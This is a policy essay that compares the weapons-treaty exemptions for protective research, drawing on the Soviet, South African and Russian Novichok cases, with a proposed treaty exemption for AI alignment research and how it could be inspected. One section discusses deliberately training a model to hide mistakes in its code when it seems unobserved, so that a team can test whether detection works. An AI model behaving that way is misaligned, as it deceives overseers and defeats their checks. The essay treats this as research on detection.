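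Soviet officials concealed the leak at Sverdlovsk by denying it, although they could have admitted it and said that the site was working on vaccines, which the convention allows. They probably denied it because an admission would have led to questions about how much anthrax the site held. The United States accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme at the 1986 review conference, as Rissanen recounts, but other governments had no way to check.

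Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 with details that the American and British governments found credible enough to raise with Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev invited the two countries to visit Biopreparat's sites. The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in all the visits and describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

The first team visited four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the arrangements had given the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed the plague laboratories, citing quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. A third had special milling machines, which the hosts said were for grinding salt. According to Smithson, Gorbachev had ordered weapons work to resume once the visitors left.

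In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, conceded that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and promised to end the programme. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site. Teams made four more visits in Russia in 1993 and 1994, three to new sites and one to an institute they had seen in 1991. At the new sites they found signs of work done since 1975, including large production lines in fortified buildings and space for filling weapons, but not what Kelly calls a "smoking gun".

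The terms of the visits made that unlikely. Russian officials defined each site by its legal ownership, so a team could enter the building next door only by giving up a visit somewhere else. The visitors never reached the military laboratories. Kelly considers that Biopreparat was peripheral to the programme and supplied it with expertise and a respectable appearance.

Russia also insisted on visits in return. Its inspectors saw the ruins of the American weapons programme, which had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. The drug company Pfizer objected so strongly to Russian visits to two of its plants that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thinks the industry's reaction contributed to the United States rejecting the BWC protocol in 2001. The trilateral process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the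 Americans did not answer.

The Soviet government would almost certainly have hidden the programme whatever the convention said. Its army had begun secret biological weapons work in 1928, long before any treaty banned owning such weapons. The exemption was more useful to the government after Pasechnik had exposed the programme. Under a ban with no exceptions, the plague research alone would have proved a violation. Because the convention allowed such research for peaceful or protective purposes, the visitors had to show what it was for. Every site they saw in Russia could have been used for either permitted work or weapons work.

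### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. The military justified the programme as a way to protect troops from chemical attack in Angola and to find new ways of controlling crowds at home. In 1994 Daniel Knobel, the military's Surgeon-General and the programme's manager, told President Nelson Mandela that the armed forces had ruled out biological weapons as dangerous and immoral, and had studied only the threat and possible countermeasures.

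The record does not support the claim that South Africa's programme was defensive. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) found no reliable evidence that South African troops had faced chemical attack in Angola. The programme began training soldiers in defence only in 1988, seven years after it started. In a secret 1989 document, Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran the project day to day, listed offensive biological research among its objectives. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, the project's biological company, developed poisons for killing the government's opponents, and members of the police and special forces received some of them. Gould and Folb found no sign of large stockpiles of lethal agents.

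While it was running, the project relied more on concealment than on the exemption. Roodeplaat posed as a private research company and looked for commercial customers. Even the committee in charge knew little about the details. The judge at Basson's trial summed up the committee's attitude to purchasing as "We give the money. You bring the product."

South Africa abused the exemption later, in its declarations under the BWC. After American and British diplomats pressed for a credible declaration in January 1995, the government reported a past "defensive biological research and development programme" that lasted from 1987 to 1992. The project's own documents showed work from 1983 to 1994, and the declaration left out everything Roodeplaat had done. South Africa repeated this account every year from 1996 to 2000, even after scientists had described the work in public.

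The programme came to light largely through criminal investigations into money and drugs. Economic crime investigators began looking into it in 1992, and journalists revealed its existence. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing ecstasy, and soon afterwards trunks of project documents turned up at an associate's home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Mandela's government had set up to investigate the crimes of apartheid, used these documents at public hearings in June and July 1998, where scientists and managers from the front companies testified.

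A court acquitted Basson of all charges in April 2002 and found some of the testimony against him unreliable. Many of the reported poisonings therefore remain allegations. Arms Control Law's *Impunity through knowledge management* (2018) adds that the way participants told the story shaped the project's legacy and their own share of responsibility.

South Africa later became a leading supporter of a stronger BWC, and other members came to trust its commitment. Rappert and Gould argue in *Verification and Transparency* that openness about the old programme was not the main reason. The change of government was probably more persuasive, since the new leaders came from the movement the programme had targeted.

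Project Coast depended little on the protective clause. Its managers had to hide plans for murder from South African courts as well as from other governments, and would have done so without any treaty. The clause mainly gave later officials a respectable way to describe what had happened.

### Russia and the Novichok agents

Russia joined the CWC in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed them all. The declaration omitted the Novichok agents, which Soviet chemists had developed at GosNIIOKhT, a state institute in Moscow, and at a military site in Shikhany, on the Volga.

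Other governments already knew of the agents because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at GosNIIOKhT, had described the programme in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992 with a colleague, Lev Fedorov. Russia was then preparing to sign the CWC. The authorities jailed Mirzayanov and put him on trial for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994.

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified a nerve agent from the same group, and the OPCW's tests found the same. Western governments blamed Russian military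 intelligence for the first attack and the domestic security service for the second, but Russia denies involvement in both.

The European Union imposed sanctions on GosNIIOKhT in October 2020. The United States sanctioned it in March 2021, along with two defence ministry institutes, the 27th Scientific Centre and the 33rd Scientific Research and Testing Institute. GosNIIOKhT had a good civilian reason to employ experts on nerve agents, because it had helped destroy the Soviet stockpile. The public evidence shows that these institutes had the expertise, but does not establish which of them made the agent used in either attack.

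The CWC's protective exemption gave Russia hardly any cover. Russia could have declared a small amount of Novichok for testing masks and antidotes, but it denied having a programme. It benefited more from the absence of Novichok agents from the treaty's lists, which lasted until June 2020. Even after that, the OPCW found that the substance in Navalny's samples resembled the newly listed agents but was not listed, though the treaty's general ban still covered it.

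A declared protective programme would probably have made these attacks riskier for Russia, because investigators would have had records of who held the agent and perhaps a sample for comparison. Russia's absence from the Schedule 1 forecasts for 2026 does not show whether it still makes such agents.

In October 2021, 45 other members used the treaty's consultation procedure to send Russia formal questions about Navalny. Russia had ten days to answer, and it replied with questions of its own. Two years later it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. The loss punished Russia politically but did not help inspectors get into a laboratory.

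### A Czech test that became an accusation

Honest protective work can also help a government accused of cheating. After the Salisbury attack, Russian officials suggested that the agent might have come from the Czech Republic, Sweden or Slovakia, according to Fox News. On 3 May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, appeared to support them when he said on television that a defence institute in Brno had made, tested and destroyed a small amount of Novichok the previous November. Russian representatives said this proved that Britain was wrong to call Russia the only source.

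The institute's work was a good example of what the exemption is for. The Government of the Czech Republic's *No substance of the Novichok type has ever been produced* (2018) explains that the work belonged to a programme for protecting soldiers and civilians and detecting weapons. The agent, A-230, was different from the one used in Salisbury. Dana Drábová, the head of the Czech regulator, told the news agency CTK that the amount could have killed "a fly" at most and was meant to train instruments to detect the substance, according to the Prague Business Journal. President Zeman also saw nothing scandalous in the work, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that the country's chemical defence unit needed to study such agents in order to counteract them.

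Czech officials then undermined a strong case by contradicting each other. Military intelligence called the substance Novichok, while the counterintelligence service called it only A-230. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Statement on the Alleged Occurrence of the Novichok Chemical Agent* put the amount at "a few micrograms". The president's office, quoted by TASS, put it at several milligrams, about a thousand times as much, although that figure was for a mixture containing the agent.

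They also disagreed about whether the institute had "produced" anything, a word its director had used on television in March. The foreign ministry said that synthesis on such a small scale did not count as production under the CWC. But the convention defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction, and the Czech government admitted that Czech law counts any chemical reaction as production.

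Officials had a better argument available. A-230 was not on Schedule 1 in 2017, so the Schedule 1 rules did not require the institute to declare it, and the general ban permits a tiny amount for protective work. Since June 2020 the same experiment would have to take place at a declared facility, however small the amount. This would be more work for the laboratory, but in a similar dispute the government could cite a record made before the accusation.

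A laboratory that trained a deceptive model to test its detection methods could face the same difficulty. A rival government could truthfully announce that the laboratory had built a deceptive model, and the laboratory would need to show what it had made, why, and what had happened to it. If its staff used words such as "train" and "build" inconsistently, their explanations would be easy to challenge.

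### Recent accusations and their evidence

The U.S. State Department's annual report on other countries' compliance discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the BWC in its 2025 edition (U.S. State Department, 2025). Smithson quotes its finding that Russia is "extensively modernizing" biological weapons facilities inherited from the Soviet Union. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the edition also raises concerns about biological research by China's military, which is using AI in that research. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) describes the department's earlier finding that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their commitments on chemical weapons.

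Critics say readers must take too much in these reports on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that an earlier edition offered little evidence, and noted that the United States was itself abandoning arms control agreements at the time. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed 35 years of American assessments of Moscow's record. This long series of accusations is useful, but the accusations do not confirm one another because they all come from the same government.

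American intelligence agencies have a mixed record of judging whether countries have biological weapons programmes. In the 1980s they correctly judged that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, though Doug MacEachin, a CIA arms control official, later said that their estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence. In 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but investigators found none after the invasion.

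The finding about modernised Russian facilities is a good reason for suspicion but weak proof of a violation, because a new laboratory at an old weapons site could serve defence or offence. Russia could reduce the doubt by letting outsiders in, but it has never opened its main military biological laboratories to them. Every year since 1992, it has told other BWC members that it has nothing new to declare about the Soviet programme.

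### What insiders could reveal about alignment research

Declarations did not expose any of these programmes. Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov revealed far more about the Soviet work than any declaration did, and a doctor's conversations with colleagues discredited the official account of Sverdlovsk. A drug arrest, rather than an insider, exposed Project Coast, but its scientists' testimony then explained what the documents meant.

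Investigators still need to check what insiders tell them. Most Soviet scientists knew only their own part of the programme. One American specialist dismissed Alibek's account of the most advanced work as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept it only after a former American weapons scientist joined the interviews. Believing an insider too readily can be worse than doubting one. The false American claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories relied on a single defector, code-named Curveball.

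The visits to Biopreparat confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites, though they could not have uncovered the programme by themselves. Inspectors at an alignment laboratory would likewise learn more if somebody had told them which experiment to ask about.

An alignment researcher might know less than Pasechnik did, however. Pasechnik directed an institute that had to build equipment for weapons, and he could hardly miss that. An alignment team could invent a training method in good faith, and managers could then copy it into a forbidden project elsewhere without the team's knowledge, so the team would have nothing to report. The useful witness would be the engineer who received the method, who might work outside the exempt laboratory.

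### Copied weights and trained people

A biological weapons programme on the Soviet scale leaves behind fermenters, storage bunkers and sometimes victims. An alignment project converted to another use might leave only copies of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and people who know how to train another model. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

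South Africa had a similar problem with Project Coast's technical records. Around 1993 the project's managers decided to put all the data on optical disks and destroy the papers. Thirteen disks went into a safe inside another safe, which the president, the Surgeon-General and the project officer could open only together. These precautions protected one set of disks but did not rule out other copies, and the trunks found in 1997 contained project documents that had not been destroyed. There is also no record that Roodeplaat's collection of microbes was destroyed, and some of its scientists thought colleagues might have taken samples for their own research.

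The scientists' knowledge was harder to secure than the data on disks. Basson travelled repeatedly to Libya after the programme wound down, which alarmed the American and British governments. In 1995 they and the new South African government agreed that the military should rehire him, as a cardiologist, because no other course seemed practical. In Russia, many of Biopreparat's senior directors kept their jobs, which made Kelly doubt that the government meant to end the programme. Alignment researchers could take their knowledge to a forbidden project just as easily, and far more of them would have innocent reasons to change employers.

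### Signs that might still show

Diversion would still leave traces, because a laboratory that only pretends to work on safety has to behave differently from one that really does. The table lists some possible traces, by analogy with the weapons programmes.

| What the weapons programmes did | What might show at an alignment laboratory | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Project Coast trained no troops in defence for seven years | Years of funding produce no test, tool or finding that other developers use | The problem is hard and the research has failed so far |
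| Former Soviet weapons scientists published only "lousy" papers, according to one of their colleagues | A strong team stops publishing, or publishes only minor results | The findings would help attackers or competitors |
| Biopreparat sites had stricter containment than their stated work required | The laboratory has far more chips, or faster connections between them, than its experiments need | It is preparing for larger experiments |
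| Soviet managers told new scientists not to talk to neighbouring laboratories | Researchers cannot find out who uses their methods | The laboratory is guarding against theft |
| Russia used legal boundaries to keep visitors out of adjoining buildings | The laboratory shares chips, storage or staff with an AI developer but insists that it is a separate body | Sharing is cheaper |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, and treating some of them as suspicious would conflict with other aims of a treaty. For example, governments would want strict security at a laboratory that held dangerous models, so secrecy alone would be poor evidence against the laboratory.

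The absence of any safety product is probably the strongest sign of a cover. A dishonest laboratory can easily imitate an honest one's security or publication policy, but to imitate its results it would have to do some real safety research, which takes time and computing power. But this sign takes years to appear. Project Coast had been running for seven years before it trained any troops, and AI methods could change completely in that time.

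Inspectors could also look for the effects of diversion outside the laboratory, as the doctors in Sverdlovsk did without entering the military site. Suppose a company releases a model that performs as well as others trained with ten times its declared computation. The company may have found a better method lawfully or trained its model to imitate a stronger one. Or it may have used a method from an exempt laboratory or understated its computation. Inspectors would have good reason to ask which of these happened, even if they did not suspect any particular alignment project.

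Copied weights would be harder to trace. A laboratory could train each of its dangerous models to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, so that anyone who suspected a publicly available service of running a copy could test it with those questions. A thief might remove the answers with further training. The method would also fail against a government that kept the copy for its own use, because outsiders could not question the model.

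## Writing and testing an exemption for alignment research

The illustrative clause below adapts the chemical and biological weapons rules to alignment research so that we can test them on particular projects. No government has proposed it. It assumes a treaty that restricts both large training runs and research that makes AI more capable.

> 1. This treaty does not prohibit research to make AI systems pursue their developers' aims, or to detect when they do not, if that purpose justifies the type of model, the amount of computation and any expected gain in capability.
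> 2. Members shall allow such research to train or modify general-purpose models above a listed size only at facilities they have named to the inspectorate.
> 3. At least 90 days before this training begins, the member shall declare the research question, methods, models, computation and expected effect on capability.
> 4. Inspectors may enter named facilities, examine records and repeat declared computations to verify that the work matches its declaration and that nobody has diverted models or methods.
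> 5. If a result raises capability by more than the declared margin, the facility shall stop the work, tell the inspectorate within 24 hours, and not use, transfer or publish the result until an independent panel decides who may have it.

Most of the clause comes from the CWC. The BWC contributes only to the first paragraph.

| Paragraph | Source in the conventions | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
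| 1. Purpose, type and quantity | Article I of the BWC, Article II of the CWC | The purpose must also justify the expected gain in capability |
| 2. Named facilities | CWC annex, rules on Schedule 1 plants | No maximum number of facilities |
| 3. Advance declaration | CWC annex, yearly forecasts | Covers research plans as well as output |
| 4. Inspection | CWC annex, inspection of protective laboratories | Covers methods as well as materials |
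| 5. Results that raise capability | None | New |

Neither convention requires a defence laboratory to stop and report because its research was too successful. The closest models for the fifth paragraph are American rules. The 24-hour deadline comes from the 2026 policy on dangerous biological research. The ban on sharing resembles the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own research restrictions. Under that act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if a private company does so by accident. It is still unsettled whether the U.S. Constitution permits this.

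### Examining an existing model

Suppose a university team wants to know whether gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of OpenAI's downloadable model, ever internally contains an answer that it does not output. The team runs the model on thousands of questions, records its internal signals, and trains a small program to interpret them. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model, five times the MIRI draft's ceiling for new training runs, but the team does not change the model.

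The clause would allow this project without a declaration or a named facility. The project's purpose is detection, and the only thing the team trains is far below any sensible size limit. If an inspector had doubts, they could use records of chip activity to check whether the chips had performed much more computation than the questions required.

The most likely dispute would be about the findings. While tracing the model's signals, the team might discover that a large part of the model contributes almost nothing, and anyone could then remove it and run the model more cheaply. Paragraph 5 would not clearly apply, because the team declared no margin that the finding could exceed.

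The chemical rules suggest a way to close this gap. The annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site allows notice at the time of transfer, instead of the usual 30 days before, for sending up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, the shellfish poison, abroad for medical or diagnostic use. Small alignment projects could likewise skip the advance declaration but still have to report an unexpected gain, though a student might not recognize one.

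### Making a model more honest and more capable

In a harder case, a laboratory invents a way to train models to admit what they do not know. It wants to try the method on a model of 100 billion parameters, using about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It declares that it expects the model's score on a fixed set of general tests to rise by no more than two percentage points. The model becomes more honest, but its score also rises by nine points.

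The clause would let the laboratory run the experiment at a named facility, then require it to stop and report the result. An inspector would need the training code and data, and copies of the model from before, during and after training. The MIRI draft already requires access to similar material for training runs above 10²² FLOP. The inspector could also repeat part of the training, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests as a way to check that countries have removed dangerous knowledge from their models.

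The choice of tests would matter a great deal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports work on ten alignment failures but checks the effect on capabilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a large improvement in programming could have gone unnoticed. Inspectors should therefore choose some of the tests themselves and keep them secret until training ends.

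A margin of two points might also be too small. *ReSI* (2026) reports the effects of a safety training method on four models. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, three models' scores changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points, while the fourth lost more. Under a two-point margin, the 2.3-point gain would have stopped the project, even though each comparison used a single run and chance could account for some of the difference. A fair rule would use the average of several runs.

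The laboratory would probably argue that its model had not become more capable. Suppose a test of 100 questions awards a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. Before the training, the model gets 60 right and 40 wrong, so it scores 20. Afterwards it gets the same 60 right, answers "I don't know" to 30 of the others and gets 10 wrong, so it scores 50. Its score has risen by 30 points although it gives no more right answers than before. Inspectors could settle this case by counting only the right answers. If those had also increased, the laboratory would have to show that it could not make the model more honest without also making it more capable, perhaps by repeating the experiment with parts of the method left out.

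### Training a model to deceive

Suppose the laboratory retrains the same model to hide mistakes in the code it writes when its inputs suggest nobody is checking, and asks a separate team to catch it doing so. The clause would allow this work at a named facility because it serves research on detecting deception. That purpose would not justify connecting the model to real websites or improving its ability to break into computers.

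Inspectors would need the training examples, a list of every copy of the model, records of network connections and the detection team's results. The detection results are the best evidence of purpose, because a laboratory that built the model for research should be able to show that someone tried to detect its misbehavior.

Inspectors could not establish that the model was otherwise harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". The facility would therefore have to guard the model as if it had undiscovered dangerous abilities.

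A rival government would probably ask why the model had to be so capable, since researchers can produce bad behaviour in models a two-hundredth of the size. The laboratory might reply that deception by small models is easy to detect, so a method that catches it proves little. That is a reasonable answer, but paragraph 1 would require the laboratory to support it with evidence, for instance by trying the experiment on a small model first.

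### Three simpler designs

A treaty could instead exempt everything called safety research, exempt a fixed list of methods, or have no exemption. The table compares how each would treat the three projects.

| Project | Specimen clause | Blanket exemption | Fixed list of methods | No exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining an existing model | Allowed, no declaration | Allowed | Allowed if listed | Usually allowed, unless the treaty bans the model itself |
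| Honesty training that raises capability | Allowed at a named facility, but the result goes to a panel | Allowed, including publication | Banned until listed, then allowed along with its gains | Banned if officials foresee the gain |
| Training a model to deceive | Allowed at a named facility | Allowed anywhere | Allowed if it uses a listed method | Depends on the wording of the ban |

A blanket exemption would be the easiest to apply but also the easiest to abuse. A company could call any product improvement safety work, and it could publish the honesty method as soon as it was ready. Ball and Hackemann document the use of alignment methods for political censorship but still oppose halting alignment research, which they consider necessary to prevent serious harm. However, a blanket exemption would also protect a government that trained models to censor and called the work alignment.

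A fixed list would let researchers look up whether their work was legal. But a laboratory can use the same algorithm to train a model to be honest or to deceive, by using opposite examples, so a list of algorithms would treat both projects alike. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another method that such a list would miss, because the method adds artificially generated text to a model's ordinary training data and needs no new algorithm. Officials would have to list kinds of data as well, and researchers with new ideas would face the same wait as under the MIRI draft's whitelist. A list would be more useful as a supplement to a clause like this one, so that researchers could use well-understood methods without the 90-day wait.

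Without an exemption, the amount of research a treaty would stop depends on what it bans. The MIRI draft would probably permit the deceptive model, because the retraining is far below the draft's limits and does not aim to make the model more capable. The American bill to ban superintelligence would probably prohibit it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, which the deceptive model would be designed to have.

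Even the university team might have trouble under the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, researchers could lose the models they need to study. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because it goes too far, but accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment. Such a pause would help little if the law also stopped people from developing those ideas.

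### Whether the exemption would swallow the ban

Critics of any exemption could say that companies would move capability research into named facilities and call it alignment. The specimen clause makes this harder by requiring laboratories to forecast the capability gain from their research. A laboratory that forecasts a small gain and gets a large one has to stop. If it forecasts a large gain to avoid being stopped, it has to explain under paragraph 1 why answering its safety question requires a gain that large.

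This would work against one big disguised project, but not against many small ones. Ten projects that each gained 1.5 points would all stay within a two-point margin, yet together they might add 15. The CWC avoids this problem by limiting a country's total stock of Schedule 1 chemicals as well as production at individual sites. The clause would need a similar yearly limit on the combined gains from all exempt projects. Gains are harder to add up than kilograms, because two methods may do the same thing or strengthen each other. Inspectors could get a better figure by applying all of a facility's new methods to one model and testing it once a year.

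AI could make the problem worse, because if AI systems can run alignment experiments by themselves, a laboratory could declare thousands of projects, far more than any inspectorate could review. A limit on total gains would still apply, however many projects it declared.

### Whether the rules would stop useful research

A strict exemption could waste the time the treaty was meant to provide. Waiting 90 days is a small burden for a mask laboratory that makes the same agent every year, but alignment researchers may change their plans after each experiment. The MIRI draft partly solves this for larger training runs by letting officials approve a set of small changes in advance. A declaration under the clause could likewise cover a set of related experiments.

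The delay would also matter less if the treaty succeeded in slowing AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if competition makes new AI systems arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. A treaty that slows development should give them longer. A 90-day wait takes up half the time between model generations if they arrive every six months, but only an eighth if the treaty stretches the interval to two years.

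Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much obstruction would be too much. In its main scenario, a regulator promises to cap monthly risk and to limit delay to 12 months. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. If those judgments were right, rules that cut researchers' productivity by more than 43% would force the regulator to break one of the promises, and smaller cuts might do so too. A treaty that allowed decades of delay would leave room for much more paperwork.

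The clause might also discourage the safety methods that companies are most willing to use. Developers call the capability and effort they give up to use a safety method a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* points out that they are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. A method that improves the model has a negative tax, yet it is the kind most likely to go before the panel. Governments could make up for this by requiring companies to use safety methods with a positive tax.

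### Who would certify the research

The governments with the most to hide would have considerable control over how the specimen clause worked, because it copies the CWC annex, under which each government approves its own Schedule 1 facilities. Such a government could name its most secret AI laboratory as an alignment centre and write a plausible declaration for it.

Inspection is the main protection against this, so it matters who can block an inspection. Under the CWC, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council. The MIRI draft instead requires its own council to approve an inspection unanimously, and that council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own laboratories, although each could still use its intelligence services to watch the other. The CWC's rule would suit an alignment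 exemption better, since those two countries would probably run most of the exempt research.

The independent panel in paragraph 5 would also need members whom the laboratory's government had not chosen. Outside checking is rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample was small and only one person assessed it, but the finding suggests that a panel could not simply adopt the field's existing practices.

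Navaie proposes that a committee including an independent reviewer and an outside expert decide whether to withhold a result. Its members would sign a public record of the decision, and at least half the members of any appeal committee would have to be new. A treaty could also draw panel members by lot from countries with no leading AI developer. These members would have less use for a stolen method than American or Chinese experts, although they could still sell it or pass it on. Neither panels nor routine inspections would help against a laboratory that a government had not declared.

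### Publishing a result or withholding it

Findings about protection against chemical weapons are often safe to share, and Article X of the CWC encourages members to exchange them. Rivals can also gain from helping each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every country has an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, and compares this to how the United States shared information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest".

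Some alignment results are comparable to nuclear locks. Sharing a way to detect deception, for example, makes other countries' systems safer without making them more powerful. The university team could usually publish its findings too. The team studying the deceptive model could publish its detection method but withhold the training examples that made the model so effective at deception.

The honesty method is different, because publishing it would give every developer the nine-point gain. But openness deters cheating. If a facility may withhold any result that raises capability, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting responsibly or stockpiling better training methods.

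Navaie's answer is to publish the evidence without the method. Drug companies, for example, publish the plans and side effects of their trials without saying how they make the drug. The proposal has four levels of disclosure:

- full publication;
- publication with dangerous details removed;
- access for approved outsiders, who can repeat the experiment;
- delayed release, with an immediate notice that a result exists and why it is being withheld.

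For the honesty method, the third level seems best. Approved researchers could check whether the method works and whether the gain is real, and a public record would show that the facility had withheld something. Competitors would know where to look if the record said that honesty training had produced a nine-point gain, so the public version might give only the date, the type of result and the date of the next review. The secrecy rule would also need an exception for employees who report violations. The MIRI draft includes one that cancels any contract that would stop them from reporting and obliges governments to offer them asylum.

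Withholding the method would also leave models already in use less honest than they could be. One solution would be to release the method and remove the extra capability from the models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2025 that techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge were insufficient. A general improvement in capability would probably be harder to remove than a particular set of facts.

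The panel could instead offset the gain by lowering the ceiling for training runs that use the method. If the method made each unit of computation twice as productive, the treaty could halve the ceiling for those runs, to 5 × 10²³ FLOP under the MIRI draft. New models would then be more honest but no more capable than the treaty already allowed. Neither convention has a rule like this, and it would depend on a good measurement of the gain. It also wouldn't offset the gain in existing models, which developers trained before any ceiling applied and could improve with a small amount of retraining. For those models, the panel would have to choose between leaving them less honest and letting anyone who had a copy make it more capable.
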